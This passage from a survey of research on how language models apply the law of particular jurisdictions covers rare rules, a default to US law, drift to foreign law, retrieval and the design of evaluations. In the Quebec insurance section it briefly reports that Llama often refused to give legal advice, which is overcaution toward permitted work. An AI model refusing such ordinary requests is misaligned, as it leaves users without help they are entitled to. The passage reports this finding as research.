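P is how much more common the dominant knowledge is than the rarer knowledge, and α and P₀ are constants estimated from the data. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to the error rate. If the error rate rises by 5 percentage points when the common rule goes from 10 to 100 times as frequent as the rare one, it rises by another 5 when the common rule becomes 1,000 times as frequent.

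This may explain why results were better for invented rules than for minority rules, but only if an invented rule has no strong rival in the training data, and many invented rules would also conflict with the majority rule. The experiment also uses the number of states that adopted a rule as a stand-in for its frequency in the training data, but California alone could supply a great deal of text about a minority rule. The experiment used at most 36 sets of facts, so the order of the three groups needs confirmation in other areas of law.

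A German rule could be at the same disadvantage as a minority American one. Even with section 657 of the German code in its prompt, a model might reject Mary Glover's reward claim because the competing American rule is much more familiar to it.

### When GPT-5 followed every rule

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, provide evidence that models do not generally mishandle uncommon rules. They repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. In the experiment's case, a passenger is seriously injured in a car accident and has $750,000 in damages for pain and similar harm. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

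Which state's law applies depends on where the judge sits. Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which in this experiment was the state where both parties lived. If they lived in Nebraska and crashed in Kansas, a Wyoming judge should apply Kansas's cap and a South Dakota judge should not. Other versions of the case reversed the two states or made one party more sympathetic, for example a paramedic instead of a drug dealer.

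GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state in every case, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Only older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges. GPT-5 made no errors on the Wyoming cases, even though most US states have abandoned Wyoming's place-of-accident rule and interference from more common rules should have made those cases harder.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the contrast. GPT-5 received briefs from both sides and the full text of the authorities they cited, so the material drew attention to the disputed rule. Doyle and Tucker supplied only a rule and a short set of facts. Posner and Saran also used eight versions of one dispute, and the original study, which appeared in 2024, may have been in GPT-5's training data. Still, GPT-5's result shows that a strong model can apply an uncommon rule reliably when it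 has the relevant texts and arguments.

Following a rule perfectly is not necessarily good judging. Posner and Saran note that South Dakota's flexible test allows discretion, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate choices. The experiment measures whether a model follows the law as the researchers defined it.

### Training data or legal tradition?

Gaps between countries could therefore plausibly come from how common each legal system is in training data rather than from its legal tradition. *Place Matters* found a 16-point gap between two common-law cities, and Doyle and Tucker found differences among rules stated in the same language and applied within one country. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), reports that models do well on bar exam questions but frequently hallucinate about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts.

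The CrossLex scores also match legal tradition poorly. On single-jurisdiction questions, 15 of the 17 models did worst on Germany and many did best on China, although both countries have civil codes. Qwen3-8B scored 94.8% for China and 57.1% for Germany, but 89.6% for California, which has a common law system. Thirteen of the models come from Chinese developers, who probably use a lot of Chinese text in training.

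The pattern is too weak to prove the training-data explanation. The German questions may have been harder, and the order changed on the matching questions, where Claude, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B all did worst on China.

Prevalence cannot explain every failure either. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could choose between old and new law within China. The country's Civil Code replaced several statutes in 2021, but the old law still governs many earlier events. For example, a court deciding a case in 2023 about a 2016 guarantee may have to apply the law in force in 2016. The study used judgments from 2022 to 2024 and treated the provisions the courts had cited as the correct answers.

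All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old law. Most of their errors came from citing the Civil Code when an earlier statute applied. Yet they correctly identified which version a provision came from at least 88% of the time and correctly answered more than 80% of abstract questions about when each version applies. A hint about the timing of the law raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%.

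The models in this test had much of the necessary knowledge but did not use it without a reminder. The amount of text about the old statutes probably does not explain this, because those statutes had produced decades of judgments and commentary. A preference for current law is a more plausible cause, and it would usually help a model answer everyday questions.

The cause of a wrong answer makes little difference to a user in Munich, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the problem. More German legal text or better retrieval should help a model that has seen too little German law, but would do less for one that struggles with civil-law method.

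To separate the effect of legal tradition from that of the amount of training text, researchers need to compare places that differ in only one of them. Los Angeles and Sydney share a tradition but probably differ in how much text exists about their law. No experiment described here compares a common-law and a civil-law jurisdiction with similar amounts of training text. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a rule, which a model cannot have memorised. They could write it once as a code article and once as a line of court decisions, then compare how well a model applies each version to the same facts.

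## When a model applies the wrong country's law

People who ask a chatbot about notice periods or tax returns often leave out the country because it seems obvious to them. The model can ask which country they mean, compare several, or assume one. The legal system it assumes is its default jurisdiction. Even when the user says which law applies, the answer can drift to another country's rules.

Researchers test for a default by leaving the country out of the question and recording which country's law the answer uses. They test for drift by naming the country and checking whether the rules and sources in the answer belong to it. A 2026 audit found that the default depends heavily on the language of the question. There is less evidence on drift, but in 2025 nearly all answers to one Australian patent question mentioned a doctrine that Australia does not have.

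### The default in English and in Chinese

For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about taxes, employment, healthcare and other public rules without naming a country. One was "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They gave each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese to four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B) and three Chinese models (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

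Each model answered under three conditions: with no added instruction, with a request to be helpful and concise, and with an order to give only its single best answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's rules each one used. The table combines the published results for the American and Chinese models. Each row covers 420 answers.

| Instruction | Language | US rules | China's rules | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
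|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| None | Chinese | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Helpful and concise | English | 25% | 1% | 1% | 28% | 45% |
| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 44% |
| Single best answer | English | 74.5% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Single best answer | Chinese | 2% | 53.3% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

Telling the models to give one answer tripled the share of English answers that used US rules, even though the instruction did not mention countries. Without an added instruction, almost half of the English answers compared several countries, which is a sensible response to a vague question. About half of the answers in Chinese used China's rules regardless of the instruction. A Chinese speaker in Chicago or Singapore could therefore get the wrong country's rules even when the model is not told to give one answer.

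The language of the question mattered more than the developer's home country. The Chinese models used US rules 81% of the time when they had to give a single answer in English, and the American models did so 70% of the time.

Wang and Suresh found an effect in the same direction in all seven models, but its size varied widely. They also reported each average with one model left out, which makes it possible to calculate the results for individual models. When the models had to give a single answer, switching from English to Chinese prompts raised the use of China's rules by an average of 57.9 percentage points in the four American models. Leaving out one model raised the average to 76.7, so that model's increase was only 4 × 57.9 − 3 × 76.7 = 1.5 points, or about one answer in 60. The same calculation gives 85 points for another American model. The US default varied less across models. In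 every model, English prompts produced at least 53 points more US answers than Chinese prompts did.

English text on the web comes disproportionately from the United States, which probably explains part of the US default. Human feedback may add to it, since American companies and annotators shape much of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. But providers can add hidden instructions that adapt answers to a language or region, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these instructions from those of training.

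The percentages measure the models' assumptions, which were not necessarily errors. Most people who ask about pensions in Chinese probably live in China, whereas English speakers are spread across many countries. The Chinese prompts were also written in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one used *xingzheng fuyi*, the statutory name of a mainland procedure for reviewing official decisions. Some of the models' preference for China's rules may therefore have been a reasonable inference.

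Real users write questions rather than noun phrases, and may mention a currency or an agency that identifies the country. One annotator labelled all the answers, although a second relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83%. The results cover only two languages and may not apply to others. Choosing a country's law based on the language would usually be right for Japanese, which has one main jurisdiction, but often wrong for Spanish or French.

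### US rules in answers to real questions

This audit counted an answer that opens with "In the United States" as a US answer, even though the user can see at once that it may not apply. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a criterion closer to harm. It collected 3,077 English questions that people had typed into chatbots and put them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with and without web search.

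An answer fails the US-bias criterion if the question doesn't indicate a country and the answer presents American institutions, dollar amounts or legal concepts as if they applied everywhere. For example, it might tell a saver that deposits are insured up to $250,000, or treat at-will employment, under which an employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, as the normal rule. The answer passes if it clearly labels the information as American or tells the user to check local rules.

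Across the three models, 9.1% of answers failed without web search and 13.1% failed with it. Only Gemini improved significantly with search. Since the average failure rate still rose by four points, the other two models together must have got worse. The significance tests covered only improvement, so they could not have detected this decline.

These rates are a poor guide to legal questions. Only 247 of the 3,077 questions concerned legal matters, and many of the others, such as one about foods high in protein, involve no national law. The failure rate on legal questions is probably higher. US bias was also hard to judge consistently. Agreement between two human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.28 before they discussed their differences and 0.40 afterwards, the lowest among the five criteria for which Ceron and colleagues report kappa. A model grader then marked the full set, so small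 differences between the rates mean little.

### A wedding dinner in four languages

The language of a question can also change which party wins. Engel showed this in 2024 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, so his percentages are out of date.

In the test case, a caterer agrees in February to supply 200 guinea-fowl dinners for a wedding in May, at €90 each. Bird flu breaks out, the authorities ban deliveries of domestic poultry, and imported birds become more expensive. The caterer now wants €120 each, or €6,000 more in total. The customer refuses and argues that the caterer bears the risk of changes in purchase prices.

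Engel asked GPT-3.5 to predict whether a court would adjust the contract. He put the case in German, English, French and Italian, collected 100 answers in each language and never said which country's law applied. He chose GPT-3.5 over the newer GPT-4o because he wanted to see a spread of answers, and newer models gave almost the same answer every time.

| Language | Answers in favour of adjusting the price | Law in the language's main European country |
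|---|---|---|
| German | More than two-thirds | Section 313 of the civil code allows adjustment if the basis of the contract has changed so much that a party cannot reasonably be expected to keep to it |
| English | About half | English courts have no general power to adjust a contract, and can treat it as ended only in extreme cases |
| French | Just over a third | Under article 1195 of the civil code, a party can ask to renegotiate if an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous, and a judge can revise or end the contract if the parties cannot agree |
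| Italian | Almost none | Under article 1467 of the civil code, a party in this position can ask a court to end the contract, and the other side can prevent that by offering fair new terms |

One of Engel's two explanations is that the model learned each country's law from texts in that country's language. German law provides for adjusting the contract, while the Italian article lets the caterer get out of it but gives no right to a higher price. The French answers could reflect older texts, because French law traditionally held parties to their bargain and article 1195 dates only from a 2016 reform.

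This explanation does not fit the English answers well. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), builders had agreed to put up 78 houses in eight months for a fixed price. The work took 22 months because of labour shortages, but the House of Lords refused to give them more than the contract price. An English court would almost certainly hold the caterer to €90, yet about half of the English answers predicted an adjustment.

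The German answers may also have been too generous. Section 313 requires a court to consider how the contract and the law distribute risk, and a caterer who promises a fixed price normally bears the risk of more expensive ingredients. Courts in all four countries might well refuse the caterer €120. In that case the German answers would be the least accurate, even though German law is the most open to adjusting contracts.

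Engel's other explanation is that the model reflected social attitudes. In the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, Germans and Britons are more likely than French or Italian people to say that most people can be trusted, which roughly matches the order of the model's answers. This is weak support because there are only four countries. Two unrelated rankings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly, and Engel compared the answers with three survey measures, which made a chance match more likely.

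Better evidence comes from three other versions of the prompt, which asked whether the customer could be expected to agree and whether an adjustment would be fair or just. The answers differed between languages there too, although a model that was simply recalling national law would have had less reason to vary. This favours attitudes over law as the explanation, but it would also fit a tendency to answer "yes" more often in German than in Italian. Asking unrelated yes/no questions in each language would have tested for that.

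In the Italian prompt printed in the paper's appendix, the question is whether a change to the contract would be just, not how a court would decide. If Engel used that wording, the Italian figure is not a prediction about courts.

Whatever the cause, such a difference would be a clear error in Switzerland, where the same federal contract law applies in German, French and Italian. A model should give a Swiss caterer the same assessment of her chances in court whichever of the three languages she uses.

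### Australian questions, foreign answers

Drift is harder to excuse than a wrong default because the user has already said which country's law applies. The Australian law firm Allens (2025) tests for it with 30 questions from ten areas of practice, such as tax, employment and intellectual property. Allens tells each chatbot in the prompt that it is "an experienced Australian lawyer" and must apply Australian law. Each chatbot answers every question three times, and lawyers award up to five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity.

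In the 2024 edition, GPT-4 came first among five chatbots with an average of 5.27 out of 10, and Gemini 1 came last with 3.64. When asked about rights in a price index, GPT-4 referred to database rights that exist in EU law but not in Australia. Other models presented foreign law as Australian. Llama 2 gave *Kirin-Amgen*, a House of Lords patent case, an invented Australian citation. Gemini 1 cited *Navitaire Inc v Jetstar Airways*, which does not exist. The real case is *Navitaire Inc v EasyJet*, an English one, and the model seems to have replaced the British budget airline with an Australian one.

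British and EU law influenced the 2024 answers more than American law did. Allens suggests that the models had learned from Australian lawyers, who generally prefer British sources to American ones. If so, models may drift toward whichever legal system local writers cite most, and a test that looks only for American influence would miss much of that drift.

The firm asked the same questions again in April 2025. The average mark for substance rose from 1.92 to 4.3 out of 5, although some of the increase may reflect a change in marking, because a central team moderated the marks only in the second year. Citations improved less. The share of answers whose legal sources were missing or invented fell from 32% to 23%, and even the best model earned only just over half the marks for citations.

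One question in 2025 was how an Australian court would interpret a patent claim in light of new gene-editing technology. Nearly all answers from all the models mentioned the doctrine of equivalents, under which a product outside a patent's literal wording can still infringe it if the differences are insubstantial. Allens points out that the doctrine is part of patent law in places such as the US and the UK but not in Australia. Some answers cited made-up Australian cases to support it. In one answer, GPT-4o correctly stated that the doctrine was not Australian law but applied it anyway, on the ground that a Canadian case had influenced Australian courts.

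A model may be especially likely to apply another country's law when the correct jurisdiction lacks the doctrine in question. Lawyers write much more about the rules their country has than about the ones it lacks, so a model's training data contains many explanations of the doctrine of equivalents and few statements that Australia lacks it. A model could make the same mistake on a German contract question by applying the common-law rule on consideration, which German law lacks.

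Even with web search, the models sometimes relied on law from outside Australia. For a contract question set in Parramatta, a city in New South Wales, Gemini 2.0 relied mostly on a crowd-sourced Canadian guide, along with an English case from 1962.

The marking scheme has no separate category for foreign law, so the scores cannot show how often drift occurred. The error rates that Curran and colleagues found for Los Angeles, London and Sydney also combine drift with every other kind of mistake. A multiple-choice test that includes options based on the wrong country's law, such as CrossLex by Yang and colleagues, can measure drift separately.

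The US Medicaid experiment gives the clearest rates. In the main count, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 25 wrong-state answers and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 10. Feng also applied a stricter check, which excluded any number that appeared anywhere in the data-book entries for the state in question. That left 15 of the 153 questions for GPT (about 10%) and 8 for Claude (about 5%).

The gap between the two models may be smaller than it looks. The main count includes only errors repeated in both runs, and GPT gave the same answer twice on 93% of questions, compared with 77% for Claude. Counting wrong-state answers that appeared in either run gives totals of 34 and 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feng also checked whether figures a model recalls well for one state turn up in its answers for others. Neither model did this significantly more than expected, but only 35 state figures were unique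 enough to trace, so the test could have missed a real effect.

### What retrieval fixed in French law

If drift comes from a model's memory, giving it the right country's statutes should help. *Open French Law RAG*, published in January 2025, reports a test of this that Mukk, Queffelec and Cargnelutti ran at Harvard's law library in autumn 2023. They collected more than 800,000 French legal provisions and built a search tool that could add the four closest matches to a prompt. GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answered ten questions in English and French, with and without these excerpts. Queffelec, a French legal scholar, assessed the 80 answers.

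Retrieval reduced the number of answers with invented content from 23 out of 40 to 13. Its effect on accuracy depended on the model.

| Model | Excerpts | Fully accurate | Partly accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| Llama 2 | No | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| Llama 2 | Yes | 0 | 14 | 6 |

GPT-4 gained four fully accurate answers and Llama 2 none, while Llama 2's inaccurate answers doubled. The numbers are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that GPT-4 was better at ignoring irrelevant excerpts, which made up 114 of the 160. For a question about the principles of environmental law, for example, the search tool returned a decree about wine and an order about the entrance exam for forensic police.

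The collection contained only French provisions, so the search tool could not introduce a Canadian guide as Gemini's web search had. The models could still add law from memory, and 14 of the 40 answers with retrieval named sources that were not in the excerpts. Mukk and colleagues did not count how many answers used foreign law, so their results show that retrieval reduced invention but not whether it reduced drift.

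Some answers used French law but applied rules for the wrong territory. The researchers asked whether it was legal to build a house within a kilometre of the coast. With retrieval, GPT-4 relied on provisions for France's overseas territories, and Llama 2 used a rule about lakes without mentioning that it concerned lakes. Another Llama 2 answer used a provision that had applied only until the end of 2016. A legal search tool therefore has to check where and when a provision applies, as well as which country enacted it.

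A purely national collection can also leave out law that is in force in the country. One question was whether a fisherman could use an electric pulse trawler, and part of the answer is in EU law. Part of the answer to the question about building near the coast is in court decisions, which the collection did not include.

Another question was whether a cow can count as real estate, which depends on a civil-law classification. French law normally treats animals as movable property, but a cow needed to run a farm can be *immeuble par destination*, meaning the law treats it as part of the land. Most answers were that cows are movable and cannot be real estate. A search for "cow" will not lead a model to this exception unless the model already has information about it.

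Search tools and models have improved since 2023, so the share of irrelevant excerpts would probably be lower today, but the choice of what to search still matters. On the evidence so far, searching a collection limited to the right country's law looks safer than searching the open web. Searching the open web brought a Canadian guide into an Australian answer and did not reduce US bias overall in the *WILDSEEK* tests. None of these studies compared the two approaches directly.

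### Harm outside the tests

Accountants in Canada have had to correct this kind of error. Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season in the magazine CanadianSME about AI-generated guidance that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. They also cite a guide by Yerty that describes chatbots bringing foreign law into British employment disputes, but this is weaker evidence because Yerty is a vendor.

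Court records show a much larger problem with AI-generated legal errors in general. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The total does not show how many involved another country's law.

Law from the wrong country may be harder for courts to notice than an invented case, because the source is real. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) that citing a real source still fails if the source does not support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction at the relevant date. A clerk who only checks whether each case exists would catch the invented *Navitaire v Jetstar*, but not a real Canadian judgment that a filing presents as Australian law.

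## Evidence from Quebec, Louisiana and other mixed jurisdictions

Mixed jurisdictions should be especially hard for a model that drifts towards common law. In a question about Germany, the language, currency and court names all suggest that US law does not apply. Louisiana lawyers write in English, use dollars and work under the US Constitution and federal statutes, but a civil code governs contracts, sales and inheritances there. In a question about Louisiana, the state's name may be the only clue that civil law applies. Quebec also has its own civil code, but shares its criminal law and other federal law with the rest of Canada.

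Louisiana also allows a better-controlled comparison between the traditions than Germany does. Louisiana and Kentucky have similar populations and share a language and federal law, but their private law traditions differ. The amount of legal text about each state could still differ too.

### A promise to a niece in Baton Rouge

Suppose an uncle in Baton Rouge texts his niece that he will give her $10,000 in June so that she can leave her job and finish her degree. She resigns, and he changes his mind.

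In most US states the promise is not a contract, because the niece gave no consideration for it. But American courts, unlike English ones, let people sue on promissory estoppel, so she may recover some or all of the money because she relied on the promise. In *Ricketts v. Scothorn* (1898), Nebraska's supreme court enforced a grandfather's $2,000 note to his granddaughter, who had given up her job as a bookkeeper.

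Louisiana law requires a lawful cause for every obligation, instead of consideration. This rule is in article 1966 of the civil code, which Justia's *No obligation without cause* (2018) reproduces. The Louisiana State Legislature's *Cause defined; detrimental reliance* gives the text of article 1967, which defines cause as "the reason why a party obligates himself". Wanting to help a niece is a sufficient cause. However, a promise made for that reason is a gift, and the code generally requires a notary and two witnesses for a gift that the donor does not hand over immediately.

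Article 1967 also lets people recover if they reasonably relied on a promise, which looks like promissory estoppel. But its last sentence rules out the niece's claim: "Reliance on a gratuitous promise made without required formalities is not reasonable."

| Answer | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| She can recover through promissory estoppel | Wrong | Majority US rule |
| She can recover under article 1967 because she relied on the promise | Wrong | Right article, without its last sentence |
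| She cannot recover because she gave no consideration | Right | Common-law rule |
| She cannot recover because the gift lacked the required form | Right | Louisiana law |

A test that graded only the result would count the third answer as correct, even though the same reasoning would give the wrong result on other facts. Suppose a man offers to sell a neighbour his boat and gives her until Friday to decide. In most states he can withdraw the offer on Wednesday, because she gave nothing in return for the time. Under article 1928 of Louisiana's Civil Code, he must keep the offer open until Friday.

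Putting the code in the prompt may not be enough to prevent these mistakes, since Louisiana is often the only state with its rule, and the models in Doyle and Tucker's experiment did worst on minority rules. Louisiana's hierarchy of sources is also unusual for an American state. Article 1, in Omnilex's *Louisiana Civil Code*, names legislation and custom as the sources of law and leaves out court decisions. Louisiana judges do give weight to a settled line of rulings, but an answer should not start from a single precedent.

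### Louisiana's own bar exam

Louisiana still sets its own bar exam. According to its October 2026 NCBE entry, the state uses none of the three parts of the Uniform Bar Exam, including the 200 multiple-choice questions, and has not adopted the NextGen version. It also does not accept multiple-choice scores from other states. The only national test it requires is a separate professional ethics exam. A score on the Uniform Bar Exam therefore does not cover even all US states.

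*The Bar Exam*, from the Louisiana Committee on Bar Admissions, describes an exam of nine papers, mostly essays, taken over three days. Five papers cover "Code" subjects, with three on the civil code, one on civil procedure and one on torts. Each of these counts twice as much as each of the other four, which cover business entities, constitutional law, criminal law and evidence, and federal courts. Candidates need 650 of 900 points.

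The Code papers therefore carry 10 of the 14 units of weight, or 71%. Only two papers, constitutional law and federal courts, mainly test nationwide law, and together they carry 2 of the 14 units. If the 900 points follow these weights, a model with perfect marks on those two papers and zero on the rest would score about 129. A model with perfect marks on all four non-Code papers would still need about 61% on the Code papers to pass.

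The exam would be a good test of whether competence in American law extends to a civil code, because each candidate answers papers on both. No published study seems to have tested a language model on it.

### Insurance questions in Quebec

A national benchmark can leave out a mixed jurisdiction. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) contains 532 questions answered from Canadian case law. It covers every province and territory except Quebec, which the researchers excluded because it follows civil law. Its scores therefore do not measure performance on the law that governs the contracts of more than a fifth of Canadians.

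The largest test for Quebec, from *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Quebec Insurance* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2026), is about insurance. Beauchemin and Khoury scanned 25 printed handbooks that prepare candidates for the province's certification of insurance representatives, and extracted 807 four-option multiple-choice questions in French. Because the books are sold only on paper, the questions are unlikely to be in any model's training data. Copyright prevents Beauchemin and Khoury from publishing the questions, so other researchers cannot check them.

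The study tested 51 models, the newest from mid-2025, first from memory and then with retrieval from 168,600 sentences of Quebec insurance legislation, standard contracts and regulatory guidance. Each model had to answer with a single letter, and always answering "c" would score 28.9%.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.1% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7% | 14.1% |
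| o1 | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.9% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 58.2% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 36.3% | 71.8% |
| French-Alpaca-8B | 31.9% | 0.1% |

Retrieval raised the scores of 26 models and lowered those of 25. The worst results are far below chance, so they cannot come from ignorance of Quebec law. Beauchemin and Khoury found that Gemini often wrote a long explanation, which the scoring program could not read, instead of a letter, and that Llama often refused to give legal advice. They call the problem "context distraction", but for these two models it is at least partly a failure to give an answer the program could count.

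With retrieval, DeepSeek-reasoner's score rose from 36.3% to 71.8%. This is the most impressive gain, but some of it may be due to more readable answers. Beauchemin and Khoury take the lower score as a sign that the model had not memorised Quebec civil law, and the rise as proof that retrieval can make up for this. Yet DeepSeek-chat, from the same developer, scored 58.2% without any retrieved text, and it would be odd if one DeepSeek model knew so much less Quebec law than the other.

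The search collection may also have been too narrow. According to its name, it is a reference corpus for automobile insurance, but the exam also covers other kinds. The only exam question printed in the paper is about a golfer hit on the head by a ball, and excerpts on car insurance would not help much with that.

Beauchemin and Khoury conclude that general models beat ones specialised in French, but they base this on a single French model with 8 billion parameters. Without retrieval, that model did slightly better than general models of about its size, such as Granite-3.2-8B (30.0%) and Qwen2.5-7B (29.8%). It came last only with retrieval, when almost none of its answers counted.

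### The claim of jurisdictional bias

Beauchemin and Khoury argue that legal AI suffers from "jurisdictional bias". They say that most legal benchmarks cover common-law countries, and that models trained on common-law texts bring in assumptions that do not exist in Quebec law. The claim about benchmarks is plausible, given how heavily LegalBench relies on American material. The claim about models is a reasonable worry, but their experiment does not test it because it left out SaulLM and LawGPT, the two models that could have shown the bias. Both were trained on legal texts, and Beauchemin and Khoury excluded them on the ground that those texts are mostly from common-law countries.

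The questions would also need wrong options based on common law. In Armand's case, the model must pick the defence that would be irrelevant if he sued the golf club. The options are warnings along the course, acceptance of the risk, shared responsibility and the Good Samaritan rule, which protects people who help someone in danger. The last is clearly irrelevant, and an American lawyer who had never read Quebec's civil code would choose it too. If many of the 807 questions are like this, o3's 76% partly measures general legal knowledge.

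A question about punitive damages would distinguish the two traditions better, because Quebec courts can award them only where a statute provides for them. Beauchemin and Khoury mention punitive damages as a concept that a model might misapply. Counting how often models chose an answer that was right in Ontario but wrong in Quebec would directly measure bias toward common law.

### A service pony and fifteen texts

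In *AI Always Has an Answer*, Éducaloi, a Quebec non-profit that explains the law to the public, describes how it tried restricting a model to reliable local sources by having the system search only Éducaloi's own articles. This reduces the risk that the model will use law from outside Quebec, but the model still has to find the right passage and draw the right conclusion from it.

Éducaloi gives the example of a person who asks whether they can take a service pony into a courthouse. An article says that certain service animals may enter but does not mention ponies. A model could reason that a pony can be a service animal and must therefore be allowed in, although a pony raises questions of space and safety that a dog does not. The answer may still be wrong even though the source comes from the right place and the logic looks sound. Éducaloi identifies this kind of error but gives no scores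 to show how common it is. It recommends that a person check any answer before someone relies on it.

A much smaller test comes from Trois-Rivières, Quebec. In *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) had a model judge whether 15 texts complied with a collection of 13 federal, provincial, municipal and international documents. The model separated all the compliant texts from the non-compliant ones, but with only 15 texts, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%. One person had also labelled all the texts.

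The test also required little knowledge of Quebec law. For every text, the model received the same short summary, based on three of the collection's 847 passages, and an instruction to act as an expert in international compliance. The documents concern matters such as data protection, not the civil code. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault are careful about how much they conclude from such a small evaluation.

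### A dog bite, a stored car and a fire in South Africa

South African private law mixes Roman-Dutch and English law and has no civil code. South African lawyers call its uncodified part "common law", which does not mean the English tradition. In *Can AI Think Like a Lawyer?*, Thaldar (2025) tested five models on 1 March 2025 with three questions set in South Africa. The models answered each question in up to 300 words, with case law. Thaldar assessed the answers on seven criteria, from naming the right legal action to considering defences.

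In the first case, a dachshund bites a visitor. All five models named the *actio de pauperie*, which makes the owner of a domestic animal liable even without fault, but DeepSeek R1 wrongly treated negligence as relevant.

In the second scenario, a garage owner stores a customer's Toyota for several months after the customer refuses delivery, and wants to recover the storage costs. Thaldar's answer is *negotiorum gestio*, a Roman-law claim for people who look after someone else's affairs without being asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model to rely solely on this claim. ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek mixed it with unjustified enrichment, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 missed it and offered unjustified enrichment and implied contract.

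An American lawyer would probably also rely on enrichment and implied contract, so Gemini and Grok may have drifted towards common law. But South African law has both doctrines too, and the models could have just confused them. The expected answer is also debatable, because *negotiorum gestio* requires the customer to be unaware that someone is managing his affairs, and this customer had sent the car back to the garage himself. Thaldar accepts that an implied contract could be the right basis if the customer knew about the storage.

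The third case gives clearer evidence of drift. A farmer burns grass on a windy day and the fire injures a neighbour's cattle. Grok described the claim as a "delict of negligence". Negligence is a separate tort in English and American law, but in the South African claim, the *actio legis Aquiliae*, it is one way to establish the element of fault. Only Claude mentioned the statute on veld fires, which in many cases presumes that the landowner was negligent.

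Thaldar ranks Claude first and ChatGPT second, with Gemini and Grok last. Case law was the common weakness. ChatGPT invented *Pascoal v Wurdemann*, and other models cited real cases for points those cases did not decide. Fifteen answers are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, and all five models have since been replaced.

### A vendor's test in the Philippines

The Philippines combines a Spanish-derived civil code with American-influenced public law, alongside Islamic and indigenous law. The only figures for AI performance on the country's bar exam come from Anycase, a company that sells legal AI to Filipino lawyers. Delos Reyes's *Anycase.ai vs. General-purpose AI* compares the company's product with GPT-4o on 120 questions from the 2024 exam.

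| System | Answers rated correct |
|---|---|
| Anycase | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o without search | 12.5% |

These percentages are not exam marks, so they cannot be compared with the 2024 pass mark of 74%, which 37.84% of candidates reached according to the Daily Tribune (2026). The exam is purely essay-based, according to PwC's *My AI-powered bar review journey*, and an essay can earn partial marks without being a reliable answer.

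The company designed the marking scheme and used a model grader, which it checked against experts' answers. The page also gives two rates for GPT-4o's invented citations without search, 45.8% in the table and 27.5% in the text. A later post, *Inside Anycase 2.0* (Delos Reyes, 2025), reports a score of 87.5% for the next version on the same 120 questions, but a developer that reuses a test can improve its score on those questions more than on new ones. GPT-4o probably did badly, but an independent test would be needed to establish by how much. Civil law, here meaning private law, is only one of the exam's subjects, and the published results do not show how the systems did on it.

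### Israel, Puerto Rico and Scotland

No published test of models on Israeli law seems to exist. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests for Hebrew chatbots, but the tasks it lists are translation, summarisation, resolving ambiguous pronouns, Israeli trivia and adding vowel marks. A model's good Hebrew is not evidence that it knows Israeli contract law. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a model on the law of Puerto Rico, which has a Spanish-language civil code within the US federal system.

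There seems to be no test of Scots law either. *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, from Linklaters, has 50 difficult questions from ten areas of practice, all on English law. Scotland shares a parliament and a final court for civil cases with England, but its contract law has no doctrine of consideration. A model that explains consideration correctly under English law could still wrongly give the same explanation to a client in Scotland.

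## Designing an evaluation for a named jurisdiction

A Munich law firm that wants to know whether a model can handle German sales contracts needs to test it on German sales contracts. The problems with existing tests suggest eight requirements for such a test.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| A named jurisdiction and a date for the law | States within one country disagree, and legislators amend codes |
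| Questions that local lawyers write from local sources | A translated question can come with the wrong answer key |
| The same facts for every country, if the test compares countries | National exams differ in difficulty, format and pass mark |
| Citations scored by the local ranking of sources | Models often reach the right result on the wrong authority |
| Baselines that use no model | Some court decisions contain the answer the test asks for |
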